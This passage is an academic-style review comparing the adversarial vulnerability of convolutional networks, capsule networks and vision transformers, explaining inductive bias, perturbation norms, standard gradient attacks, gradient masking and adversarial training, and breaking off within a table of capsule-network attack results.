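# Adversarial vulnerability of convolutional networks, capsule networks and vision transformers: does inductive bias matter?

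## Three architectures, their built-in assumptions and how attacks are measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. The best classifiers are neural networks, which have adjustable parameters, often many millions of them. A training algorithm adjusts these parameters until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. These networks are accurate, but an attacker can make one mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by adding a small, carefully computed change to the pixels, often one that people cannot see. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the Inception v3 network mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

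Different image classifier designs make different assumptions about pictures. Convolutional networks, which date from the 1980s, look for the same small patterns everywhere in the image. Capsule networks, in the version that became popular in 2017, are designed to assemble objects out of parts. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut the image into squares and let every square exchange information with every other. The idea of comparing these three comes from Gu's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, which examines the role of architecture in robustness.

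An early observation gives reason to doubt that inductive bias plays a large role in adversarial vulnerability. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that networks with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same perturbed picture. But this observation predates vision transformers and the 2017 capsule network, and some architectures could still be more vulnerable than others.

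### Inductive bias

Many functions can fit the same training images but disagree on other images. An inductive bias is an assumption, built into a model's structure or training, that makes it prefer some of these solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, also locate these assumptions in both the architecture and the training algorithm. The training recipe is everything about training other than the architecture (data, augmentation, optimizer, schedule, regularization). Two networks with different architectures usually have different recipes as well, which complicates comparisons between the architectures.

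Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a large enough network can represent a function that resists adversarial perturbations, since such networks can approximate any function. But ordinary training only optimizes for correct answers on the training images, not on slightly altered versions of them. The network's behavior on those altered images comes from its inductive biases, which is why the architecture might matter.

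### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the kernel's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For a picture $X$ with $C$ colour channels and a kernel $k$ covering $P \times Q$ pixels, the result at position $(i,j)$ is

$$H_{i,j} = \sum_{c,\,p,\,q} k_{c,p,q}\; X_{c,\;i+p-1,\;j+q-1},$$

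with the sum running over every channel $c$ and every row $p$ and column $q$ of the kernel. The grid $H$ is a feature map. Its values are large where the picture resembles the kernel's pattern. A layer has many kernels and so produces many maps, which the next layer treats as its own input picture.

This formula encodes two assumptions. The first is locality, meaning that each $H_{i,j}$ depends only on a small window of the picture. The second is weight sharing, meaning that the same weights apply everywhere, because $k$ has no index for position. A locally connected network has the same small windows but a separate kernel for each position, so theorists use it to separate the effects of the two assumptions. On a synthetic regression task with input size proportional to $d$, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, proved that convolutional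 networks need only about $\log^2 d$ training examples. Locally connected networks need on the order of $d$, and fully connected networks, which have neither assumption, need at least on the order of $d^2$.

Even a correct assumption does not always help. Mori and Weber studied networks that learn to imitate a convolutional "teacher", so weight sharing was a correct assumption for the task. With $P$ uncorrelated input positions, weight sharing sped up learning by exactly a factor of $P$. On natural images, whose positions are strongly correlated, a locally connected network without weight sharing ended with lower error than the convolutional network when the labels were noisy and the learning rates were equal. When learning rates were tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network did better early and the convolutional network late. These results concern the number of examples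 and the speed of learning, not perturbations, but they show that "convolutional bias" includes at least two separate assumptions, local connectivity and weight sharing.

Weight sharing makes convolutional layers shift equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the features by a corresponding amount. If every pixel moves one column to the right, each window holds what the window to its left held before, so the feature map also moves one column to the right, except at the edges. The classifier's final answer should normally stay the same, a property called shift invariance. Convolutional networks partly achieve this by pooling, which replaces each small block of a feature map with its largest or average value.

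Max pooling is only approximately invariant to shifts. Pooling the row of feature values 0, 0, 5, 0 in blocks of two, keeping the larger value of each block, gives 0, 5. Shifting the row one step right gives 0, 0, 0, 5, and the output is still 0, 5. Shifting the original row one step left gives 0, 5, 0, 0, and the output changes to 5, 0 because the 5 has crossed a block boundary.

Global average pooling goes further and averages each feature map over all its positions. Mori and Weber's convolutional model does essentially the same by summing over positions, and it is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the other. Real networks are not exactly invariant, because they skip positions between layers and real pictures do not wrap around. Some convolutional networks end in fully connected layers, with a separate weight for every position, instead of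 pooling globally. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, note that such networks lose some of their spatial invariance. But for some simple classifiers, exact shift invariance provably shrinks the margin, the gap between two classes that a perturbation has to cross.

### Capsule networks

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, objected to pooling because it discards the precise position of things. They also argued that convolutional networks handle shifts by design but need more detectors or more training data to handle other changes of viewpoint. They proposed using capsules, which are groups of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length indicates whether something is present, and its direction encodes properties such as angle or stroke thickness.

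Their network for MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, starts with an ordinary convolutional layer that extracts features with 256 kernels of 9 by 9 pixels. A second convolutional layer, moving two positions at a time, produces 1,152 primary capsules of eight numbers each, with 32 types of capsule at every position on a 6-by-6 grid. Capsules of the same type share weights across the grid, as in any convolution.

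Then comes the new part. Every primary capsule $i$ predicts what the vector of every digit capsule $j$ should be, by multiplying its own vector $u_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$. The prediction is called a vote:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i.$$

The idea behind the matrix is that a part and the whole stand in a fixed spatial relation. If a capsule has found the loop of a 6 at a certain tilt, the matrix can convert this into a prediction of the tilt of the 6, and the same matrix should go on working when the digit turns. Each digit capsule adds up the votes it receives, with weights $c_{ij}$, and a squashing function then rescales the sum:

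$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\;\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}.$$

Squashing keeps a vector's direction and forces its length below 1, so the length can represent a probability. A sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, one of length 1 to 0.5, and one of length 10 to about 0.99.

The weights $c_{ij}$ are not parameters that training fixes. The network computes them afresh for each image by dynamic routing, an iterative procedure that gives more weight to votes that agree with one another. Each pair of capsules has a running score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero. On each pass the network turns one primary capsule's scores into weights that sum to 1,

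$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}},$$

computes all the digit capsules $v_j$ with those weights, and then adds to each $b_{ij}$ the agreement $v_j \cdot \hat{u}_{j|i}$, a scalar product that is large when the vote points the same way as the capsule it was cast for.

With ten digits and all scores at zero, a primary capsule starts by giving each digit a weight of 0.1. Suppose its vote for the digit 7 has an agreement of 1 and its other nine votes have an agreement of 0. The weight for 7 then rises to $e/(e+9)$, about 0.23, and each of the others falls to about 0.085. If the next pass gave the same agreements, the weight for 7 would reach $e^2/(e^2+9)$, about 0.45. Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes, and the third would use these weights, so the capsule would still send over half its weight to the nine digits for which its votes showed no agreement. Longer votes can produce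 larger agreements and sharper routing.

The training loss pushes the correct digit's capsule to a length of at least 0.9 and the others to 0.1 or less. A reconstruction network of three fully connected layers also learns to redraw the input image from the correct capsule's vector, with all the others set to zero. Sabour and colleagues added its squared error to the loss, with a weight of 0.0005, to encourage the capsule to encode how the digit was written. The complete system had an error rate of 0.25% on MNIST, against 0.39% for a convolutional baseline with about four times as many parameters. Without reconstruction, the system's error rate was 0.35%.

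Capsule networks owe much of their reputation for robustness to an experiment in which networks trained only on shifted digits had to classify digits that were also slightly rotated, sheared or rescaled. The capsule network got 79% right and a convolutional network got 66%. Gu and colleagues later objected that the convolutional baseline was weak because it lacked global average pooling. The experiment also didn't test adversarial robustness, since nobody chose the transformations to make a particular network fail.

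The part-whole idea brings further assumptions. One is that each location holds at most one instance of the kind of thing a capsule represents, which Sabour and colleagues call a "very strong" assumption. They add that capsules work best when they can account for everything in the image, including clutter. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they needed an ensemble of seven networks to reach 10.6% error, about what convolutional networks achieved when first applied to that dataset. They attribute this result partly to backgrounds too varied for a network of reasonable size to model.

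### Vision transformers

Transformers came from language processing, where they take in a sequence of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied one to pictures with as few changes as they could. They cut the image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares, each holding 768 colour values. One learned matrix $E$ converts each square $x^n$ into a vector, its token. To the sequence of $N$ tokens they add one extra token $x_{\text{class}}$ that corresponds to no square and whose final value serves to classify the image. Last comes a learned position embedding, a vector for each place in the sequence:

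$$z_0 = \left(x_{\text{class}},\; x^1E,\; x^2E,\;\dots,\; x^NE\right) + E_{\text{pos}}.$$

The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, twelve in the "Base" model. The core of each block is self-attention, an operation that updates each token with a weighted average over all tokens, the weights being computed from the tokens themselves. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each of length $D_h$. Then

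$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = A\,v.$$

Row $i$ of $A$ lists how much each token contributes to the new token $i$. A token contributes more when its key matches token $i$'s query. The softmax makes the entries in each row positive and sum to 1. Each block runs several of these operations in parallel, as "heads" with separate matrices, and then applies a small two-layer network to each token separately. The attention heads' combined result and the network's result are each added to the input of that step instead of replacing it.

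Sabour and colleagues called dynamic routing a "parallel attention mechanism", and like self-attention it computes its mixing weights from the image through a softmax. But the two methods normalize these weights in opposite directions. In dynamic routing, the weights from each primary capsule to the digit capsules sum to 1, whereas in self-attention the weights on each token's inputs sum to 1. One token can therefore dominate the updates of all the others at once in self-attention.

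According to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a vision transformer assumes very little about images. Self-attention spans the whole picture from the first block. The position embeddings start without any information about which squares are neighbours, so the network has to learn this. When the researchers left the embeddings out, so that the squares became an unordered collection, accuracy in a test with five examples per class fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%.

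A trained transformer still learns some of what a convolutional network has by design. Squares that lie close together get similar position embeddings. In the lowest blocks, some attention heads average over most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby squares. This local attention is less pronounced when a convolutional network processes the image first, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that it does the job of early convolutional layers.

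Learning these regularities takes data. After pre-training on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), the transformers did worse than residual networks (ResNets), a standard kind of convolutional network. With pre-training sets of 14 million to 303 million images, they caught up and went ahead. The paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias." That looks right for accuracy, but the difference in training data confounds comparisons of adversarial vulnerability, because a transformer good enough to be worth attacking has often been trained on many more images than the convolutional network it is compared with.

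### Ordering the architectures by amount of bias

Gu's thesis ranks the three architectures by inductive bias. Capsule networks have the most, because they build in steps modelled on information processing in the human brain. Convolutional networks come next, and transformers have the least, because they can combine information from across the image even in their lower layers. The ranking is appealing because it would let one simply ask whether robustness rises or falls with inductive bias.

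Capsule networks add an assumption about parts and wholes, but they drop the assumption that the same weights should apply at every position. The vote matrices $W_{ij}$ differ between the 36 grid positions as well as between types of primary capsule, so what the network learns about a loop in the top left corner does not carry over to a loop in the middle. With 1,152 capsules, ten digits and 128 weights per matrix, the network needs about 1.47 million weights; sharing one set of matrices across all positions would reduce this to about 41,000. Gu and colleagues likewise treat the non-shared matrices as equivalent to a fully connected layer. They also show that if the matrices are shared and the routing is removed, the step becomes a convolution with one-pixel kernels followed by global average pooling, as at the end of an ordinary convolutional network.

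The transformer, at the other end of the supposed scale, also begins with a convolution. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes the token embedding as a convolutional layer whose kernel size and stride both equal the side of the square patch. Later layers also share weights, since each applies the same query, key and value matrices and the same small two-layer network to every token. After the first step, however, the transformer has no built-in locality, and its position embeddings let it treat identical patches differently depending on where they are.

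| Assumption | Convolutional network | Capsule network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features depend on small regions | In every convolutional layer | In the two convolutional layers | Only in the token embedding |
| Same weights at every position | Yes, except in any fully connected layers at the end | Up to the primary capsules; not in the vote matrices | Yes, apart from the position embeddings |
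| Parts stand in fixed relations to wholes | No | Yes | No |
| Mixing weights depend on the image | No | Yes, through routing | Yes, through self-attention |

No architecture has more of every built-in assumption than another. The capsule network shares weights across positions the least, but it is the only one of the three with a built-in assumption about parts and wholes. Counting the training examples each design needs, as Wang and Wu did for locality and weight sharing, could put the architectures on a single scale, but only for one task at a time. A capsule network might need few examples to cope with rotated digits and a great many for cluttered photographs. It is therefore more useful to ask how adding or removing a particular assumption, such as locality or routing, affects robustness. Gu's own experiments also give the ranking little support as a guide to robustness, since the thesis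 concludes that capsule networks, despite their extra bias, do no better than convolutional ones.

### Radius, norms and grey levels

An attack's change to an image usually counts as small if its size, measured in a stated norm, is no more than the perturbation radius ε. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner describe three norms in common use, but caution that no norm measures human perception perfectly. For a perturbation δ, $L_0$ counts how many pixels changed, regardless of the amount. $L_2$ is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so an $L_\infty$ radius lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε.

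Perturbation sizes measured in different norms are not comparable. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing each value by 4/255 gives an $L_\infty$ size of about 0.016 and an $L_2$ size of about 6.1. The same change to a 32-by-32 colour picture has the same $L_\infty$ size but an $L_2$ size of 0.87.

Image files usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.0039. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that 8-bit images discard anything finer. A perturbation radius of 4/255 lets every value move by up to four levels. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level, so saving the perturbed image in an ordinary file would round each value back to where it started.

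Experiments at a radius of 0.001 measure how steeply a network's output changes very close to an image, and they can distinguish undefended networks that would all fail at a larger radius. They do not measure what an attacker could do with an image file. A radius of 4/255 is nearly sixteen times as large, so a network can look fairly robust at 0.001 and lose all its accuracy at 4/255. Many disagreements over whether one architecture is more robust than another depend on this difference in radius. The pixel scale also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues' most famous example uses ε = 0.007, which looks like almost two grey levels but is one, because their network rescaled its inputs to a different range.

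The same paper partly explains why such small changes can matter. Suppose a single neuron adds up $n$ input values with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker raises each input by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs and a change of one grey level, that is about 590 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that whole networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, a claim that has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its perturbed version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one.

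### Attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack and radius. Most of the attacks discussed here are white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters and gradients. The attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to lower it.

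The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, θ the parameters and $y$ the correct label. Every value moves by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, at a generous ε of 0.25, it gave a so-called maxout network an error rate of 89.4%.

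PGD, short for projected gradient descent, takes repeated gradient steps that raise the loss while staying within the radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With a step size α smaller than ε,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right),$$

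where Π moves any value that has strayed outside the radius back to the nearest permitted one. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation that works. In the form given in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018), the $L_2$ version of their attack in effect minimizes

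$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\!\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

The $Z_i$ are the network's logits, the class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The second term falls until class $t$ leads all others by κ, and the constant $c$ balances fooling the network against keeping the change small. The attack is slower than FGSM and generally stronger. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as a stronger benchmark for defences. DeepFool also searches for a minimal $L_2$ perturbation. It repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and takes a step based on that approximation until the label changes.

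A successful attack by any of these methods proves that the network is vulnerable, but a failed one may just be a poor attack. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded against it on every image.

### When attacks fail for the wrong reason

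Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are uninformative, so gradient attacks fail even though small adversarial perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the causes into steps with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Seven of nine defences at a leading machine learning conference that year relied on such masking.

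Nobody has to intend it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how the standard loss can produce masking all by itself. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x Z_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, every term is close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all logits by a constant brings this about without altering a single decision. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in just this condition: PGD got almost nowhere until they divided the logits by a constant, after which its robust accuracy dropped sharply. This matters a good deal for comparing architectures. Two designs may produce logits of different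 sizes, and then the same PGD settings amount to a weaker attack on one than on the other.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for minimal perturbations. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Figures obtained with PGD alone, which include many of the early comparisons between architectures, should be read with some caution.

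Another check for masked gradients is a transfer attack, which computes a perturbation on one model and applies it to another, so masking in the target does not block it. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), the telltale sign of masking is that attacks without access to the gradients succeed where white-box attacks fail. This check is relevant to capsule networks because their gradients can mislead an attacker. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, however, because perturbations often lose force on a different model, and two very different architectures may resist each other's perturbations while each remains easy to attack directly. Longer lists of symptoms have the same weakness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers have come to treat five common signs of masking as a sufficient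 test, although some cases of masking do not fit them.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is also the most obvious one. Adversarial training means training on perturbed images that are generated against the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state it as two nested problems,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right).$$

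The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most, and the trainer's outer problem is to choose parameters that keep the loss low under that perturbation. The training program runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the parameters on the perturbed batch, so each update takes several times more computation. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on FGSM images, cutting a maxout network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Using PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks and 64% against the weaker transfer attacks.

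They also found that network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A network large enough to classify clean images well can be too small to classify them robustly, because the boundary between classes needs a more complicated shape to stay far enough from every training image. Adversarially trained architectures therefore have to be matched for capacity as well as training recipe before a difference in robustness can be attributed to convolution or self-attention layers.

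## Attacks on capsule networks compared with convolutional networks

The idea that capsule networks resist adversarial perturbations comes mainly from *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018), which introduced the second capsule design. The 2017 network used a single vector to encode both an object's presence and its properties. The 2018 design uses a 4-by-4 matrix for the object's pose relative to the viewer and a separate number for the probability that the object is present. Routing uses expectation-maximization (EM), a standard clustering algorithm, and activates a higher capsule when the votes for it form a tight cluster. Hinton and colleagues reported "far more resistance to white box adversarial attacks" than a convolutional network showed.

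### The early claims

Hinton and colleagues used test images from smallNORB, a set of grey-level photographs of toys in five classes. The convolutional baseline had two convolutional layers with max pooling and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, with 4.2 million parameters in all. It got 5.2% of the clean test images wrong, while the capsule network got 1.8% wrong with only 310,000 parameters. The researchers attacked both networks with FGSM and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes several smaller FGSM steps and is close to PGD. Under both attacks, the capsule network kept much more of its accuracy at the same ε.

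At an ε of 0.2, FGSM reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to well below the 20% expected from guessing among five classes, but the capsule network's accuracy never fell that far at any ε tested. A working attack should bring accuracy close to zero at a large enough radius, because the attacker can then turn any picture into a picture of something else. If accuracy levels off at chance, the attack is probably degrading the picture without steering it towards a wrong class. The capsule network's result may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to the network's robustness.

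Hinton and colleagues checked for gradient masking. The capsule network's gradient contained fewer exact zeros than the convolutional network's and was about two orders of magnitude smaller, compared with a gap of sixteen orders of magnitude in a known case of numerical failure. The difference in size should matter little, since FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. These checks rule out the crudest kind of masking, in which the gradient vanishes, but the gradient could still point in a poor direction for the attack.

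They also computed perturbations on one convolutional network and applied them to the capsule network and to a different convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. Gradient masking would produce this result, since the capsule network's advantage disappears once the attacker stops using its gradients. However, transfer attacks are an imprecise test of robustness, and the same perturbations might affect two networks about equally even if one is more robust.

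*Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (Hahn, Pyeon and Kim, 2019) used a better baseline. It replaced only the last two layers of ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, with capsules. In self-routing, each lower capsule feeds its own vector through a small learned layer, and a softmax turns the result into the weights for the higher capsules, so routing no longer depends on votes agreeing. The self-routing network had 0.9 million parameters. One convolutional baseline kept the original average pooling and had 0.3 million, while another added a convolutional layer to reach 0.9 million.

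Hahn and colleagues attacked these networks with FGSM at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and also with BIM. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), FGSM succeeded much more often against the convolutional baselines than against the capsule networks. It succeeded least against self-routing, and adding capsules to each layer lowered its success rate further. They suggest that a capsule layer works like an ensemble, in which the errors of many weak predictors average out. If they are right, the protection does not come from agreement between votes, the assumption most particular to capsule networks. But the main evidence is again a one-step attack, which often fails against networks that a longer attack would break.

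### The smallest perturbation under four attacks

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) were the first of these groups to use a wider range of attacks, in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a convolutional network and a capsule network on each of four datasets, keeping each pair's clean accuracies within 0.25 percentage points of each other. They ran each attack until it fooled the network, without limiting the perturbation's size, and recorded its $L_2$ size. A larger value suggests a more robust network.

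Two of the attacks were DeepFool, which succeeds with any wrong class, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had to produce a specific wrong class chosen at random. The boundary attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from random noise that already fools the network and moves towards the original image, staying close to the border between classes. The universal attack averages FGSM steps over many images to build one perturbation that lowers accuracy across those images to below 50%.

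The table gives the average perturbation sizes, with the convolutional network first and the capsule network second.

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Universal | Boundary (gradient-free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.07 / 2.02 | 1.40 / 1.82 | 6.71 / 11.45 | 3.07 / 3.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 2.61 / 5.31 | 1.24 / 0.93 |
| SVHN | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.46 / 8.59 | 2.42 / 1.88 |
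| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 2.45 / 2.70 | 1.38 / 0.72 |

DeepFool needed a perturbation nearly twice as large on the capsule network as on the convolutional network for every dataset except CIFAR-10. The boundary attack needed a smaller perturbation on the capsule network for every dataset except MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it needed 0.72 for the capsule network and 1.38 for the convolutional network. If capsule networks kept their class boundaries farther from the images, both attacks should need larger perturbations on them. Gradient masking would explain the mismatch, because misleading gradients hinder DeepFool but don't affect the boundary attack.

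Comparing DeepFool with the Carlini–Wagner attack strengthens the suspicion. DeepFool aims for the nearest wrong class and Carlini–Wagner for a random one, so DeepFool should need the smaller perturbation. It did on the convolutional networks for all four datasets, but on the capsule networks it needed a larger one for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Although the two attacks ran on different random samples of images, DeepFool very probably missed smaller perturbations on the capsule networks. The universal attack seems to have missed some too. Michels and colleagues found that universal perturbations computed on convolutional networks transferred well to capsule networks, while those computed on capsule networks were larger but transferred less well to convolutional networks.

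These results do not prove gradient masking. Researchers usually prove masking by showing that a gradient-free attack finds smaller perturbations than gradient attacks on the same network, and the boundary attack never did. Its perturbations were always larger than DeepFool's, often several times larger, so its random walk stopped well short of the nearest boundary. The differences between architectures may partly reflect how fast that walk converges on each. On each of the four datasets, the same network was weaker against both the boundary attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients. The capsule networks' gradients were therefore usable, at least in the form the Carlini–Wagner attack used.

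It is also hard to tell from these numbers which architecture is more robust. The smallest perturbations for the convolutional networks come from DeepFool, while those for the capsule networks mostly come from a targeted attack, which is harder because it must produce a chosen class. An untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack on both would have been a fairer comparison. Michels and colleagues conclude that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily" as convolutional ones, and that it is hard to decide which is more prone to attack. The clearest case is CIFAR-10, where the capsule network was weaker against all three attacks on individual images.

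### How squashing flattens the gradient

The squashing function offers one concrete way for a capsule network to mislead a gradient attack. Let $r$ be the length of a capsule's summed votes before squashing. Afterwards the length is $r^2/(1+r^2)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dr}\,\frac{r^2}{1+r^2} = \frac{2r}{(1+r^2)^2}.$$

*The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (Ye, Li and Shen, 2025) uses the same expression as a step in its proof that routing converges. The slope is 0.5 at $r=1$ and about 0.002 at $r=10$. The output of a high-confidence class capsule therefore barely changes when an attacker changes $r$ slightly, even if a moderate change to the image could reduce $r$ a lot.

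Training pushes capsules towards this flat part of the curve. The usual target length of 0.9 for the correct class corresponds to $r=3$, where the slope is 0.06. The target of 0.1 for the wrong classes corresponds to $r=1/3$, where the slope is 0.54, nine times as steep. An attack on the squashed lengths thus gets most of its gradient from the wrong classes and little from the correct one. FGSM and PGD take the sign of the gradient, which removes a factor common to the whole gradient but can't restore the balance between classes.

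DeepFool should be affected more, because it uses the slope to estimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose a capsule has $r=10$, which gives it a length of 0.990, and the label changes at a length of 0.5. That length corresponds to $r=1$, so the true distance is 9. Linear extrapolation from the slope at $r=10$ gives a distance of about 250. A step based on that estimate overshoots the boundary and makes the perturbation far larger than necessary. Michels and colleagues report that they limited the size of each DeepFool step "for better results", which is consistent with this explanation.

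For the Carlini–Wagner attack they converted each squashed length $F$ into a logit by the formula $Z=\operatorname{arctanh}(2F-1)$. Some algebra shows that this undoes the squashing exactly:

$$\operatorname{arctanh}(2F-1) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{F}{1-F} = \tfrac12\ln r^2 = \ln r.$$

The slope of $\ln r$ at $r=10$ is 0.1, about fifty times the slope of the squashed length. By contrast, Michels and colleagues describe DeepFool as linearizing $F$ itself. This difference would explain why one gradient attack did well on capsule networks and the other did badly, but it is a guess, because they did not report how large $r$ was in their networks. $F$ also flattens out for the convolutional network, where it is a softmax output in their notation.

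The calculation also doesn't apply to the 2018 matrix capsules. Hinton and colleagues dropped the squashing function from these as "an unprincipled non-linearity" and used a logistic function for the probability that an object is present. A logistic curve also has flat ends, but the numbers are different.

### Computing the loss on the votes

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, built an attack specifically for capsule networks. They reasoned that dynamic routing may obscure the gradient, since it is the main difference between capsule and convolutional networks. This explanation is separate from the squashing problem, because routing could mislead an attacker even if nothing squashed its output.

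Routing could plausibly shrink the gradients that pass through its weights. Each routing weight $c$ comes from a softmax, and its slope with respect to its own score is $c(1-c)$, which is 0.25 when $c$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $c$ is 0.99. Ye and colleagues observe that routing algorithms tend to push the weights towards extremes, especially over many passes. The effect may be mild with the usual three passes. Gu and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture and did not measure the gradient directly.

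They compared ResNet-18 with a capsule network that built its primary capsules from the same ResNet-18 layers, and trained both with the same optimizer and schedule. Clean accuracy was nearly equal. ResNet-18 reached 92.18% on CIFAR-10 and 94.46% on SVHN, and the capsule network reached 92.80% and 94.16%. The attack radius was 1.0 for the two $L_2$ attacks. For $L_\infty$ it was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 (about eight grey levels) and 0.047 on SVHN (about twelve).

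The ordinary attack takes the logarithm of each output capsule's length as a logit and runs the loss gradient back through the routing. The vote attack skips the routing. For each class it averages the votes of all $N$ primary capsules, squashes the average, and computes the loss from that:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\!\left(\log g\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{u}_{j|i}(x+\delta)\right),\; y\right),$$

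where $g$ is the squashing function. The attack then counts as successful only if the complete network, routing included, gets the perturbed picture wrong. The robust accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 | Capsules, ordinary attack | Capsules, vote attack | SVHN: ResNet-18 | Capsules, ordinary attack | Capsules, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6 | 44.55 | 26.21 | 14.57 | 58.32 | 49.16 |
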